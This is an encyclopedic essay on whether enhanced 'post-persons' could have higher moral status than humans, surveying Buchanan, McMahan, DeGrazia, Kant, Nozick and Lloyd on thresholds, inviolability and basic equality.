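# Post-persons and basic equality: whether beings of higher moral status could be humanity's equals

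## Moral status, basic equality and the idea of a post-person

A post-person is an imagined being that would count for more morally than an ordinary adult human. The idea belongs to the ethics of human enhancement, the branch of applied philosophy concerned with drugs, genetic changes and implants that might raise human capacities above their usual range.

Most people think that a human being matters more than a sheep, and many philosophers explain this by mental capacities that humans have and sheep lack. Most people in liberal societies also think that no human being matters more than another, although humans differ a good deal in those capacities. Since 2009, philosophers have debated whether both beliefs could still hold if there were minds as far above ours as ours are above a sheep's. They debate this even though enhancement may never produce such minds, because the answer bears on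 why human beings are one another's equals now.

### Standing, status and personhood

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Allen Buchanan. Agar (2013), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?*, quotes his definition that a being has moral standing "if it counts morally, in its own right". A being either has standing or lacks it. On most views a dog has it, because we have a reason not to make the dog suffer that does not depend on the feelings of its owner or anyone else. A fingernail lacks it, and nobody needs to justify cutting one up and throwing it away. Moral status is comparative, so two beings may both have standing while one of them counts for more. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* (Clarke and Savulescu 2021) compares this to ranks of nobility, in which an earl outranks a viscount and a viscount outranks a baron.

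Jaworska and Tannenbaum, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, use "moral standing" as another name for moral status, so readers have to check which sense each author intends. On their account, a being's status consists in the reasons that others have to treat it in certain ways for its own sake. Full moral status, the level that people ordinarily ascribe to adult humans, brings above all a very strong presumption against killing the being, experimenting on it or making it suffer, even where doing so would save several others. Some philosophers add a strong reason to come to its aid, and a smaller number add a strong reason to treat it fairly when distributing goods. A farmer, for example, does not have to be fair between cows and chickens. A lower status could therefore take more than one form. As Timmer points out, the reasons to protect a being's rights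 and interests may be weaker, or fewer of its rights and interests may matter.

Full moral status is usually attributed to persons. In this literature, a person is a being with certain capacities, rather than a member of the human species, and philosophers disagree about which capacities are required. On the Kantian conception, which Buchanan prefers, a person is capable of practical reason and can answer to others for what it does and hold them to account in turn. On the Lockean conception, a person is a rational, self-conscious being, aware of itself as having interests that persist over time. Agar illustrates both conceptions with a sheep that engineers give implants to raise its mental powers to those of a human adult. The exact changes might depend on whether the engineers were aiming at a Kantian or a Lockean person, but in either case the sheep would now qualify for the protections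 that persons have. Powell, in *The biomedical enhancement of moral status*, makes the same point about a dog and observes that virtually all parties to the debate agree on it. They disagree about whether enhancement could likewise raise humans to a higher moral status.

A well-known problem with defining persons by their capacities is that newborn babies and people with very severe cognitive impairments do not have the capacities on either list, yet most people are certain that they have full moral status. Jaworska and Tannenbaum survey the attempts to justify that conviction without extending the same status to most animals, and find none that fully succeeds. "All humans" and "all persons" are thus different classes, although writers on equality often switch between them without saying so.

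### What basic equality claims

Basic equality is the claim that all persons have the same moral status, whatever their talents, merits or circumstances. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025), the claim is that all humans have equal worth and "all count the same". Most contemporary political theorists accept some version of basic equality, including many who do not want to equalise incomes.

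In *Basic equality* (2008), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron considers what it would mean to reject basic equality. Someone who did so, such as a philosophical racist, would have to believe that a morally fundamental division runs through humanity, like the one many people see between humans and other animals. To affirm basic equality is to deny any such division. In a later lecture, from which New York University's law school published an extract under the heading *What Makes Us Equal?*, Waldron distinguishes this equality of worth and dignity from what he calls surface-level equality.

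People can be basic equals while differing in intelligence, strength, virtue and how well their lives go. Basic equality does not mean that people ought to have equal shares of anything. Egalitarians use it as a premise in arguing for equal shares, but others accept the premise and dispute the conclusion. Basic equals can also differ in power. A slave and a slaveholder were basic equals even at the height of slavery, which is a large part of why slavery was wrong.

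Early defenders of basic equality had to answer the thesis that some groups of people were inferior by nature. They partly disputed the facts. Mary Wollstonecraft argued in 1792 that women seemed weak because their upbringing had made them so, and the Haitian scholar Anténor Firmin argued in 1885 that the anthropologists who measured skulls had started from the conclusion they wanted. But they also denied that even real natural differences had any bearing on worth. Wollstonecraft asked why physical strength should prove anyone's general superiority when nobody took it for a source of virtue elsewhere.

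Disputing the facts would not help defenders of equality in the case of post-persons, who are superior by stipulation and would remain so whatever reforms were made to schools or laws. Defenders would have to rely on the moral claim alone and apply it to differences far larger than any among humans. Philosophers who want to secure that claim often look for a range property, which everyone has equally even though the underlying capacities vary.

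### The post-person

Imagine a woman whose genes scientists altered before her birth so that she can read and absorb the twenty volumes of the *Oxford English Dictionary* in a few minutes, do very difficult calculations in her head, and foresee the effects of her choices decades ahead. She is a post-person only if she also has a higher moral status than her unaltered neighbour, for instance if it would take a greater good to justify sacrificing her than to justify sacrificing him. Post-persons would still be persons. Following Buchanan, Agar reserves the term "mere person" for someone like the neighbour, who meets the criteria for personhood but not for any higher moral status.

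"Post-person" refers to a moral status and does not specify a kind of body or level of intelligence. Clarke and Savulescu use "post-human" for humans with radically enhanced capacities, such as an IQ above 200 or telepathy, and whether any post-human would be a post-person is a separate question. In *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, McMahan (2009) defines "supra-persons" by capacity, as beings whose psychological powers would exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the highest nonhuman animals. He then asks whether a higher status would follow. Most of the discussion concerns altered humans, but the definition of a post-person does not require them, and Clarke and Savulescu include artificial intelligence and uploaded minds among the possible cases.

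### Four things that are not higher status

If the enhanced woman can expect to live for three hundred years, and to enjoy things that her neighbour cannot, she loses more than he does by dying early. That may be a reason to rescue her first from a fire, but it does not show that she has the higher status. Jaworska and Tannenbaum make the point with a human and a rabbit. Death may be far worse for the human, and the reason to save the human correspondingly stronger, even if the two have the same status. On David DeGrazia's "Interests Model", as Douglas (2012) describes it in *Self-serving bias and the structure of moral status*, all sentient beings have the same status, though we owe some of them more because their interests are more numerous or stronger. Many people who believe in equality already make a similar distinction about killing. They consider the murder of a twenty-year-old and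 the murder of a woman of eighty equally wrong, even though the twenty-year-old loses more.

People also confuse higher moral status with better character, partly because "moral enhancement" can mean either. Agar distinguishes the two. Enhancing moral disposition would improve how someone acts, say by increasing empathy and cooperativeness, as Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson have proposed. Enhancing moral status would strengthen the being's own claims to help and to protection from harm. A kind nurse has no stronger right to life than a selfish one. The two are connected on the Kantian view, which holds that the capacity to make moral judgements entitles persons to respect. Someone might argue that a vastly greater capacity deserves more respect, but that argument would rest on the capacity itself, and a record of good conduct would not be enough.

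Power is easier to separate from moral status. The political theorist Francis Fukuyama has worried that posthumans might enslave ordinary humans. If they did, they would be wronging beings whose moral status was intact, as human slaveholders did. Agar excludes this scenario by assuming that post-persons never abuse their power and treat mere persons exactly as they deserve. He worries that mere persons might turn out to deserve little. A being could also have higher status but no power, like an unconscious post-person in a hospital run by mere persons.

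The confusion of higher moral status with a right to rule is older. Aristotle held that some people lacked the capacity for significant deliberation and foresight, and so were natural slaves who needed the direction of natural masters. His step from superior judgement to a right to command needs its own defence, because how much a being counts and whom it may command are separate matters. A baby with the same moral status as its mother has no authority over anyone. Similarly, a being might count for more than we do without having authority over us, or have excellent judgement about our lives without counting for more than we do.

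### More of the same consideration, or a new kind

In *Enhancing Moral Status?*, a 2011 essay for the National Humanities Center, Ron Sandler proposed a test for distinguishing a change in a being's moral status from a mere change in how it should be treated. On his account, moral status is a matter of the type of consideration a being is due, such as compassion, respect or gratitude. Dogs and dolphins are both due compassion, although it would not be compassionate to take a dolphin for a walk. Sandler then imagines mice with engineered cognitive capacities that suffer stress from handling that leaves ordinary mice calm. Their keepers ought to handle them differently, but their status is unchanged because they are still due compassion. If chimpanzees acquired the autonomy and practical rationality of adult humans, however, and those capacities are the basis of human rights, their status would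 change because they would now have such rights, a kind of consideration they were not owed before.

Sandler's test works well for distinguishing higher status from stronger interests, but it is narrower than other writers' use of "status". If it took a greater good to justify sacrificing the enhanced woman than to justify sacrificing her neighbour, both would have the same kind of protection, but she would have more of it. This seems to be no change of status by Sandler's test, though McMahan considers it the most important case of one. It seems better to follow Timmer and let status vary in weight as well as in kind, since otherwise a definition would settle much of what the philosophers dispute.

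Sandler's notion is very wide in another respect, since it includes the gratitude and loyalty we owe to particular beings because of their history. He believed humans could in principle gain a new status, but said it was not obvious to him what would produce one. He suggested radically greater empathy, or freedom from physical dependence and vulnerability. A reader of the essay replied that enhancement might create "moral sages", to whom the rest of us would owe deference in moral decisions. Such deference could count as a status in Sandler's sense, but it need not in Buchanan's comparative sense, because we can take a sage's advice about whom to save without thinking the sage should be saved first.

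### The debate since 2009

Powell credits Buchanan with the first systematic treatment of the subject, a 2009 article that expressed serious doubt about whether enhancement could raise anyone above the status of a person. McMahan, who had read it in draft, replied the same year in an essay mainly about people with severe cognitive limitations. He suggested that entirely new capacities, rather than greater degrees of existing ones, might ground a higher status. *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status* (Douglas, 2011) discussed this possibility and the fear that such beings would harm unenhanced humans by existing. In 2012 DeGrazia tentatively defended the Interests Model, and Douglas was among the commentators. Agar's article, published online in 2012 and in print in 2013, argued that post-persons are possible and that it would be wrong to create them. Douglas was sympathetic to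 the first claim but not the second, and argued that *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed* (2012). Persson, another commentator, accused Agar of bias in favour of mere persons.

These authors disagree about several separate questions. Whether a status above personhood is possible depends on what gives beings their status. Whether humans could recognise such a status depends on evidence, so it could be possible even if humans could not recognise it. Agar, for example, thinks that post-persons are probably possible, but that mere persons could never adequately describe what made them so. Another question is whether humans would lose any protection if post-persons arrived. Sandler, in the National Humanities Center essay, maintains that unenhanced humans would keep their status because they would keep the capacities and relationships on which it rests. When a critic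 pressed him, he allowed that the right way to treat them might still change in some circumstances, as it does when more people have a claim on the same goods. Agar expects a drastic change in how they should be treated.

Equal moral status may be compatible with being governed by others for one's own good. A ward is someone whose interests count but whose decisions another person may make for her benefit. A child of seven ordinarily has full moral status, as Jaworska and Tannenbaum note, but adults may still treat her paternalistically in some respects. Beings far more capable than we are could therefore agree that humans count as much as they do and still decide that humans should not run their own lives.

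## The view that personhood is the highest moral status

Allen Buchanan gave the best-known defence of the view that no being could have a higher moral status than a person. He presented it in "Moral Status and Human Enhancement" (2009) and returned to it in *Beyond Humanity?* (2011). He doubts that there are higher statuses but does not claim to prove that there are none.

### Equality and the single threshold

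Buchanan begins with basic equality, which he calls the moral equality assumption. It covers everyone who has the characteristics sufficient for personhood, however well or badly they reason. A surgeon who killed a muddled and impulsive patient for his organs would do as great a wrong as one who killed an eminent judge.

Buchanan treats personhood as a threshold. Agar contrasts thresholds with wealth, which increases with every extra coin. Buchanan writes that for the status of a person, "what matters is whether one has the capacity in question", and that how well someone uses it makes no further difference. Agar's engineered sheep would therefore gain status by crossing the threshold, but a person given more practical reason would not. She would presumably be "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being". Buchanan adds, in a passage that McMahan quotes, that equal status is compatible with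 "inequalities in the very characteristics that confer moral status".

This part of the argument establishes less than it may seem to. People believe the moral equality assumption because of what they think about human beings, who all fall within a fairly narrow range of capacities. Read literally, though, the assumption also covers post-persons, since they would be persons too, so anyone who grants it has already granted that they would be our equals. Agar makes this point with a distinction borrowed from Douglas. Above a strong threshold, no further gain in capacity raises status, while above a weak threshold, moderate gains make no difference but very large ones could. A weak threshold would explain the equality of the patient and the judge just as well. Buchanan needs a strong threshold, so he needs a reason to think that even an enormous gain would not raise a person's status.

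### Why accountability suits the view

Buchanan holds this view because he bases the status of persons on the capacity for "mutual accountability through the giving and heeding of reasons". He follows contractualist philosophers, who understand morality in terms of what people can justify to one another.

Suppose a man parks across his neighbour's drive. She can ask him why, and he can explain that he was taking his father to hospital, or admit that he has no excuse and move the car. If she has the car towed, he can ask her for a reason too, and she owes him one even if she is much cleverer than he is. If a cow were standing in the drive, she could chase it away, though she ought not to hurt it. She could not ask it to justify itself, because a cow does not take part, as the man does, in the practice of exchanging reasons.

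In *Still unconvinced, but still tentative*, a reply to DeGrazia, Buchanan (2011) bases the high status of persons on the capacity for accountability alone. Anyone who has this capacity is entitled to be reasoned with. Others must not manipulate them like an object, may coerce them only under certain conditions, and may hold them responsible for what they do. Buchanan finds it hard to see how a greater capacity for accountability, however great, could have moral implications as important as these.

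This challenge is hard to meet. A post-person might notice reasons that we miss and weigh them faster, but we could still reason with each other. We could also hold each other accountable. If she proposed to sacrifice one of us for her own kind, he could demand a justification, and her superior understanding would give her less excuse for ignoring him.

The single threshold is much harder to defend if status rests on cognitive capacities in general. Terrill (2021), in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons*, argues that people who reserve full moral status for persons are committed to ranking post-persons above us. He gives full status to beings with sophisticated cognitive capacities and partial status to beings with rudimentary ones. He argues that if post-persons existed, ordinary human capacities would count as rudimentary, and humans would drop to partial status. This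 works only because "sophisticated" is a relative word, so the arrival of more capable beings can lower the status of everyone else. Being answerable for one's actions is not relative in that way, since someone who can explain himself to his neighbour today could still do so after post-persons arrived. Terrill also defines post-persons as beings with the higher status and assumes that they will exist, which is a large part of what Buchanan disputes.

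Basing moral status on accountability still allows for a higher status in one case. Post-persons might have a practice among themselves that differs from exchanging reasons as much as exchanging reasons differs from training a dog. If we could not take part in it, Buchanan's grounds for ranking persons above non-persons would suggest ranking post-persons above us. Nothing he says rules this out, but nobody has described such a practice.

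### Inviolability and the demand for a description

Buchanan also holds that persons are inviolable. On the view he favours, researchers may sacrifice rats if the expected benefits are great enough, but they may not sacrifice persons. If nobody may ever sacrifice a person for the benefit of others, it is difficult to see how any being could have greater protection from sacrifice.

The difficulty disappears if inviolability comes in degrees, as McMahan believes. A defender of the single threshold could accept this and argue more narrowly that crossing the threshold of personhood changes the kind of justification others need for harming a being. Benefits that merely outweigh the harm are no longer enough. A further rise in status would only increase the benefits required. That difference is real, but it would do little to console someone who was sacrificed because his protection was weaker.

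Agar thinks Buchanan's most serious point is that it is unclear why greater powers should put anyone in a higher moral category. We can easily describe people who are more intelligent than we are, but each description seems only to add to their powers. Buchanan places the burden of proof on those who believe in a higher threshold, and says that unless they describe what it would be like, the claim "is not convincing". He concedes that we should not "confuse a failure of imagination with conceptual incoherence", so he leaves open the possibility that a higher status exists although nobody has managed to describe it.

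Whether that burden is fair depends on what the other side claims. If someone says that a particular woman's enhancements give her a stronger right to life than her neighbour has, they surely owe the neighbour an explanation. A philosopher who says only that some unknown being might have a higher moral status than all of us is claiming much less, and it seems too strict to require them to describe that being.

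McMahan accepts much of this. He suspects, like Buchanan, that merely augmenting our existing capacities would not produce a new status, and he reports that the philosopher Frances Kamm raised similar doubts about an earlier version of his essay. His reason is that people who believe in a threshold between humans and animals generally attribute it to something different in kind, rather than to humans having more of something animals also have. They can hold this even if the difference developed gradually from capacities in our animal ancestors. He therefore looks to entirely new capacities as the basis for a higher status.

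### Kant on rational beings of any rank

The idea that superior abilities do not bring superior status is much older than the enhancement debate. In his essay "Conjectural Beginning of Human History" (1786), Immanuel Kant retold the opening chapters of Genesis as a story about how human beings began to use reason. *Kant on the History and Development of Practical Reason* places the essay in the Enlightenment genre of conjectural history, whose writers speculated about the stages early humanity might have passed through. Kant meant the story to be possible and to help explain what human reason is, whether or not events had happened that way.

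In Kant's story, human beings acquire reason in four steps. A human being first chooses a food that instinct does not recommend, and so discovers that he can choose how to live. Next he learns to influence desire, with the help of the fig leaf, and then he begins to worry about the future. Finally he understands, however obscurely, that he is the true end of nature and that no other creature on earth can compete with him for that position. In a passage Korsgaard quotes in *Fellow Creatures*, the man then tells the sheep that nature gave it its pelt for his use, and from then on he regards animals as "means and instruments" and no longer as his fellows.

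With this last step, Kant writes, human beings became the equals of all rational beings, whatever their rank. He refers to the verse in Genesis in which God says that the man has become "like one of us". They are equal in that each has a claim to be an end in itself, to be valued as such by everyone else, and not to be used by anyone merely as a means. Kant adds that higher beings might surpass humans beyond all comparison in natural gifts, but would still have no right to treat humans however they pleased.

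The argument depends on separating two ways of looking at reason. As an instrument for satisfying desires, reason is one natural gift among others, and a higher being could have far more of it than we do. Kant grounds equality in the claim to be an end, which a rational being makes for itself and must acknowledge in others, and he explicitly rejects grounding it in reason as an instrument. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) he draws a similar contrast between price and dignity. Greater understanding can make one man more useful than another and so raise his price, but a person has a dignity that commands respect from every other rational being in the world, and he can value himself as their equal.

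Kant's higher being is thus in much the same position as Buchanan's enhanced person. But the story illustrates the equality of rational beings more than it proves it, and the essay offers little to persuade a reader who doubts that reason has this special importance. The step that makes humans the equals of higher beings also makes sheep into instruments, which few philosophers now accept. Buchanan does not accept it, since he grants that dogs have moral standing because they can feel. He therefore cannot adopt Kant's sharp division unchanged, and has to show that accountability is important enough to justify the large difference in status that remains between persons and animals.

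### Buchanan's reply to DeGrazia

DeGrazia tried to show that personhood is not the highest moral status. He argued that post-persons would be about as justified in ranking themselves above us as we are in ranking ourselves above animals, since a great enough difference in degree amounts to a difference in kind. A well-trained dog, he said, is already slightly accountable, because we can expect it to come when called and not to bite friends of the family. If we place dogs below us because they are so much less accountable, post-persons could place us below them for the same reason.

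Buchanan replies that even the most intelligent dogs lack the capacity for accountability. He seems to be right about dogs. A dog that comes when called has learned to do so, but it cannot ask whether the call was reasonable or offer an excuse for staying away. If dogs have none of the capacity, DeGrazia cannot start his comparison from a difference of degree between them and us. Buchanan agrees that the beings DeGrazia imagines, who are impartial and almost never weak-willed, would be more admirable than we are. But he denies that they would have a higher moral status, just as we deny that the most admirable people we know have one.

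Buchanan then presents DeGrazia with a dilemma. DeGrazia could give up thresholds among accountable beings and say that the greater a being's capacity, the higher its status. There would then be indefinitely many ranks, and ordinary people would differ in rank, which hardly anyone is willing to accept. Or he could keep the idea of a threshold, but then he must explain where the higher one lies, and Buchanan finds no such explanation in DeGrazia's article.

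DeGrazia answered in *Genetic Enhancement, Post-persons, and Moral Status* (2012). He allowed that Buchanan had made "a decent case" that persons are accountable and dogs are not. But he doubted that the youngest persons are significantly accountable, or that a meaningful break separates the youngest persons from the most cognitively complex animals. His main objection was that making accountability the only property that matters seemed "somewhat arbitrary and perhaps ad hoc". Philosophers have also proposed awareness of oneself over time, agency, symbolic thought and moral agency in a broader sense as grounds of full status. DeGrazia found these no less plausible, and said the evidence shows that they come in various forms and degrees.

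This objection is serious because so much of Buchanan's case depends on accountability being all-or-nothing. If status depended instead on awareness of oneself over time, the contrast between persons and animals would be less sharp, and it would be easier to imagine a being whose awareness exceeded ours as ours exceeds a dog's. Buchanan can reply that accountability explains the particular things we owe to persons, such as reasoning with them and holding them responsible. But whether accountability explains why killing them is so wrong is less obvious, since a person who is killed loses more than the chance to give and receive reasons.

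### Why the threshold lies where it does

Buchanan demands an account of the higher threshold, so it is fair to ask him for an account of the lower one. He admits that it may have "a fuzzy lower boundary", but he thinks this is harmless because we can identify clear cases of beings that have the capacity. Other defenders of equality give the same answer, and *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* criticizes it in detail. The paper distinguishes vague thresholds from arbitrary ones. A threshold is vague if there are clear cases on both sides and a range between them in which no fact settles whether a being meets it. It is arbitrary if nobody can justify putting it at one degree of the capacity instead of the next.

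The minimum voting age is a familiar example. Almost everyone agrees that three is too low and thirty too high, and a legislature might narrow the choice to between sixteen and twenty-one, but within that range it has to pick arbitrarily. People can live with this for voting, but it is harder to accept when beings on one side of the line may be sacrificed for the general good and beings on the other side may not. Calling the threshold vague does not remove the problem, because the vague range has its own edges, and two almost identical beings can fall on opposite sides of an edge.

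Buchanan could give a better answer by saying that any capacity for accountability, however slight, is enough. He would then not need to choose a degree, and he would have a good reason for the threshold's location, since it is where there begins to be somebody to reason with. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* objects to a parallel view about autonomy on the grounds that we have no principled account of which underlying abilities, and how much of each, make up even minimal autonomy. Natural laws explain why water freezes at a particular temperature, but nothing comparable explains when autonomy begins. The same seems true of accountability. A toddler becomes answerable for hitting his sister at some time between his first and seventh birthdays, but his parents could not say when, and they probably could not work it out from any further facts about his brain.

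If the slightest capacity is enough for full moral status, a small child who can be sorry for what he did has that status, which most people will welcome, but so would a chimpanzee with a trace of the same capacity. Buchanan's reply about dogs therefore has to hold for every animal he wants to place below persons, and he would have to raise the status of any animal for which it failed.

Buchanan explains what changes at the threshold of personhood and roughly where it must lie, though he cannot place it exactly. This uncertainty does not help his opponents much on the question of post-persons, who would be far above the threshold, and an unclear threshold below us is no evidence of another one above. But it does make his position less comfortable, because he has to hold that very small differences near the threshold can greatly change a being's status, while enormous differences above it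 cannot change status at all.

### McMahan's suspicion

McMahan's remaining objection is that we have an interest in believing in a single threshold. He describes a world that contains supra-persons but still has only one threshold. Supra-persons, we ourselves and all humans with severe cognitive limitations are equals above it, and every animal is below it. He writes that this "seems too congenial to be true" and looks like a product of "self-interest, or conceit, or favoritism toward our own". His suspicion is reasonable, because people have often drawn moral lines just beneath themselves.

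A defender can reply that Buchanan's own view is less favourable to humans than the one McMahan describes. If all and only those who can be accountable for reasons have the high status, newborn babies and people with the most severe cognitive impairments do not have it on that ground. Someone constructing a theory to flatter humanity would be unlikely to choose this result, so although it is a serious problem for the view, it counts against the charge of favouritism. The view would also give the high status to any accountable creature of another species, including Agar's engineered sheep.

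The belief that greater ability brings no higher status has also often been inconvenient for the people best placed to reject it, because it implies that clever and powerful people count for no more than anyone else. We would benefit from it only in the unusual case where other beings were cleverer than us, and we did not adopt it with that case in mind. If post-persons came to accept a single threshold, nobody could accuse them of bias in their own favour.

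These replies weaken the suspicion but don't remove it. Humans drew the line, and even on the accountability view, nearly all adult humans are above it and probably all other animals are below it. But a convenient belief can still be true. To show that this one is false, McMahan would need to identify a capacity that would plausibly give its possessor a higher moral status than persons have. He offers some candidates but concedes that his speculations about supra-persons "prove nothing".

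## The view that a higher status than personhood is possible

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), thirty-five years before McMahan wrote about supra-persons, the American philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether beings from another galaxy might stand to us as people usually think we stand to animals. The book's third chapter considers a position he labels "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". On this position, people may sacrifice an animal whenever the benefits to others exceed the animal's loss, but strict constraints forbid them to sacrifice one human being for another. Nozick asked what could justify this difference, and whether a similar one might exist between people and beings of higher status.

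Nozick sketches an "elitist hierarchical view" with three moral statuses. Beings at the top may not be sacrificed for the sake of any other organism. Those in the middle may be sacrificed for beings above them but not for their equals, and those at the bottom may be sacrificed for their equals or superiors. If animals are at the bottom and humans are at the top, the middle is empty, and Nozick suggests that humans may belong there.

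Nozick imagines visitors from another planet who pass in childhood through every stage of moral development that our psychologists can identify. They say that they then go through fourteen more, each necessary for entering the next, but they cannot explain these later stages to us. They also say that it is permissible for them to sacrifice us for their well-being, or at least to preserve their higher capacities, and that they could not see this as children. Nozick does not conclude that we should believe them, because a later stage can be worse than an earlier one. People reach senility only after maturity, but nobody recommends it for that reason. Still, he admits that it is hard to judge the visitors' claim on its merits while knowing that such authorities disagree with us and that we may be wrong.

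If humans rank between animals and some higher kind of being, a human who never encounters or affects a higher being has exactly the protection that an absolute ban on sacrificing humans would give her. Every real case that people have had to judge, such as whether a surgeon may kill one patient to save five, involves only humans and animals. Putting humans in the middle therefore has the same implications for these cases as putting them at the top, and the two theories differ only about imaginary cases. This weakens the case for putting humans at the top, though it is not evidence that they are in the middle, because people became confident that humans are inviolable without ever having to judge a case involving higher beings.

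Nozick also doubted that intelligence or foresight alone could explain the constraints that protect us. He conjectured that the explanation involves a person's ability to shape her life by an overall plan, and so give it meaning. Perhaps someone who treats other people in certain ways thereby concedes that her own life is meaningless too. He thought such an argument might lead at least to the middle status, which constrains how humans treat one another. It would leave open how higher beings may treat humans.

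### Why McMahan thinks that nobody is inviolable

Nozick's middle status keeps an absolute ban on sacrificing humans for one another. McMahan thinks that few people outside the stricter religious traditions really believe in such a ban. Most people think it is wrong to kill an innocent person intentionally, but would accept such a killing if it were the only way to stop others from killing a very large number of innocent people. Agar gives the example of sacrificing a few workers at a nuclear power plant to prevent its reactor from destroying the nearby town.

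McMahan also argues that absolute prohibitions are arbitrary. Suppose that torture is wrong whatever the consequences. Among acts of torture, one must be the least bad for its victim. A very slightly less bad act does not count as torture, perhaps because the interrogator lets the prisoner sleep an hour sooner. No absolute prohibition covers this act, so the interrogator may do it to prevent a great catastrophe. But he may not keep the prisoner awake for the extra hour, even to prevent a vastly worse catastrophe. The same problem arises for a ban on killing the innocent. Some acts will fall just outside it, for instance because they cause the death slightly less directly, or because the victim narrowly misses counting as innocent.

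An absolutist might answer that every rule has borderline cases and that people need rules anyway. But anyone who would sacrifice the reactor workers has given up absolute inviolability, even if they reject the argument about torture.

McMahan concludes that most people really regard everyone as violable, though to very different degrees. Their behaviour suggests they think they may sacrifice an animal for a meal only slightly more appealing than one without meat. They give fetuses an intermediate degree of protection and adult humans a very high one. Douglas describes the same differences as differences in how liable a being is to be permissibly harmed. If protection comes in degrees, a being could in principle have more of it than we do.

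### How many lives would justify a killing

McMahan assumes, for the sake of argument, that killing one innocent ordinary person is permissible if it is the only way to prevent others from wrongfully killing about a thousand such people. He then supposes that supra-persons exist. It might be permissible to kill an ordinary person to save significantly fewer than a thousand supra-persons, perhaps 950 or 900. But saving a thousand ordinary people might not justify killing one supra-person, and it might take 1,100 or even 2,000. He says only that these judgements do not seem implausible.

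But before giving the figures, McMahan adds two assumptions about supra-persons. They have a substantially greater capacity for well-being than we do, both at any one time and over a whole life, and they live significantly longer on average. These assumptions alone could produce the figures. Suppose that an ordinary person who dies loses forty good years and a supra-person loses the equivalent of eighty. Saving 500 supra-persons would prevent as much loss as saving a thousand of us, even if nobody's loss counted for more than anyone else's. McMahan's 900 looks high by comparison. Killing a supra-person would inflict twice the usual loss, so we should expect the figure of 2,000 from someone who thought that supra-persons had the same status as us. A supporter of DeGrazia's Interests Model could accept every one of these figures.

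McMahan could reply that most people do not think killing the old is easier to justify than killing the young, although the old have less to lose. Someone who feels that it would take 2,000 lives to justify killing a supra-person may therefore be responding to her status after all.

A better test would give the supra-person no more to lose than her ordinary neighbour. She might have an illness that will kill her within a few years, so that she can expect only as much future good as he can. If justifying killing her still required saving more lives than justifying killing him, larger interests could not be the reason. Probably far fewer readers would share McMahan's intuition about this case.

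### A multiplier for harm

Lloyd (2021), in *Moral status, luck, and modal capacities*, sets out a formula that helps to separate status from interests while discussing Shelly Kagan, who thinks that people have a higher moral status than animals. Under this formula, a harm of size *h* to a being is permissible only if it secures a benefit of at least *m* times *h*, where the multiplier *m* rises in proportion to the victim's status. If persons were absolutely inviolable, their multiplier would be infinite. If all beings with moral standing had the same status, they would have the same multiplier, and any differences in how we should treat them would have to come from differences in *h*.

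Suppose researchers can test a new treatment only by making one subject ill for a month, a harm of 10 units. If the subject is a rabbit with a multiplier of 2, the treatment must bring benefits of at least 20 units. For an ordinary person with a multiplier of 1,000, the benefits must be at least 10,000 units, and for a supra-person with a multiplier of 2,000, at least 20,000. But the researchers would also need 20,000 units if the supra-person had our multiplier of 1,000 and lost twice as much from the illness, a harm of 20 units, because she would have done so much with the month. We therefore can't tell from the required benefit whether she has a higher status or only more to lose.

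The multiplier is easier to see when one being would be killed to save others of its own kind, because the value of such a life is then on both sides and cancels out. Lloyd, following Kagan, thinks that many people would allow a surgeon to take one healthy rabbit's organs to save five other rabbits, but would not allow the same thing among humans. On that view, the multiplier is at most five for a rabbit and more than five for a human. McMahan assumes that a thousand persons would have to be saved to justify killing one, which would put our multiplier at about 1,000. He does not say how many supra-persons would have to be saved to justify killing one supra-person, although that number would best show whether it was harder to justify sacrificing them than us.

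McMahan's other figures let us calculate how many supra-persons must be saved to justify killing one supra-person. If saving 900 supra-persons does as much to justify a killing as saving 1,000 persons, each supra-person saved counts for about 1.11 persons. If killing a supra-person requires saving 1,100 persons, it should therefore require saving only 990 supra-persons. That is almost the same as the 1,000 persons who must be saved to justify killing one person, so supra-persons would be no harder to sacrifice for one another than we are. If it requires saving 2,000 persons, it should require saving 1,800 supra-persons, nearly twice the human number. McMahan chose his numbers only as illustrations, so this calculation cannot settle what he thinks about supra-persons. But a reader could accept some of his figures without giving supra-persons any stronger right against sacrifice.

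Status might also affect the figure of 1.11. Lloyd distinguishes two ways one being could outrank another. The higher-status being's rights might be harder to override, which is what the multiplier measures, or harms and benefits to it might matter more to how good or bad an outcome is. In the second case, a supra-person's life could count for more than an ordinary person's even if both had the same amount to lose.

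It is hard to find a case that supports this view. Kagan judges that if a person and a mouse have equally painful toothaches, it matters more to relieve the person's. Lloyd agrees that we should relieve the person's, but for a different reason. He thinks she has more at stake than the mouse, because toothache stops her from properly enjoying her friends or getting on with her work. He instead imagines a person and a dog who each stub a toe while doing nothing in particular. The pains are equal and brief, neither expected them, and both forget them at once. Lloyd is inclined to think that the person's pain matters no more than the dog's. If he is right, a supra-person's stubbed toe should matter no more than ours.

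Lloyd believes that all or almost all animals have the same status as we do, but he grants that many people's intuitions support a hierarchy of rights more firmly than a hierarchy in the importance of equal pains. The case for a status above personhood is likewise stronger if it concerns what it would take to override a supra-person's rights than if it concerns how much a supra-person's pain matters.

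The formula does not fit Nozick's hierarchy, because it gives each victim a single multiplier regardless of who benefits. On Nozick's view, no benefit to other humans could justify sacrificing a human in the middle position, but a benefit to higher beings may only have to exceed the human's loss. Nozick noticed that a theory that only adds up the value of lives could not give this result, because it would permit exchanging one human life for another of equal weight, which leaves the total unchanged. Being harder to justify sacrificing is therefore a different kind of superiority from being someone for whom humans may be sacrificed, and a supra-person might have only the first kind.

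### Capacities that humans lack

Someone who accepts McMahan's figures still needs a reason why supra-persons should have greater protection. One possible reason is that protection rises steadily with some capacity, such as autonomy. McMahan knows of nobody who holds this view, since it would also rank ordinary people by how reflective and self-controlled they are. He suggests there might instead be another threshold above the one that separates us from animals. Presumably all supra-persons would be equals above it, just as all persons are equals below it. He makes a possible exception for a severely impaired supra-person, who might be psychologically indistinguishable from an ordinary adult human.

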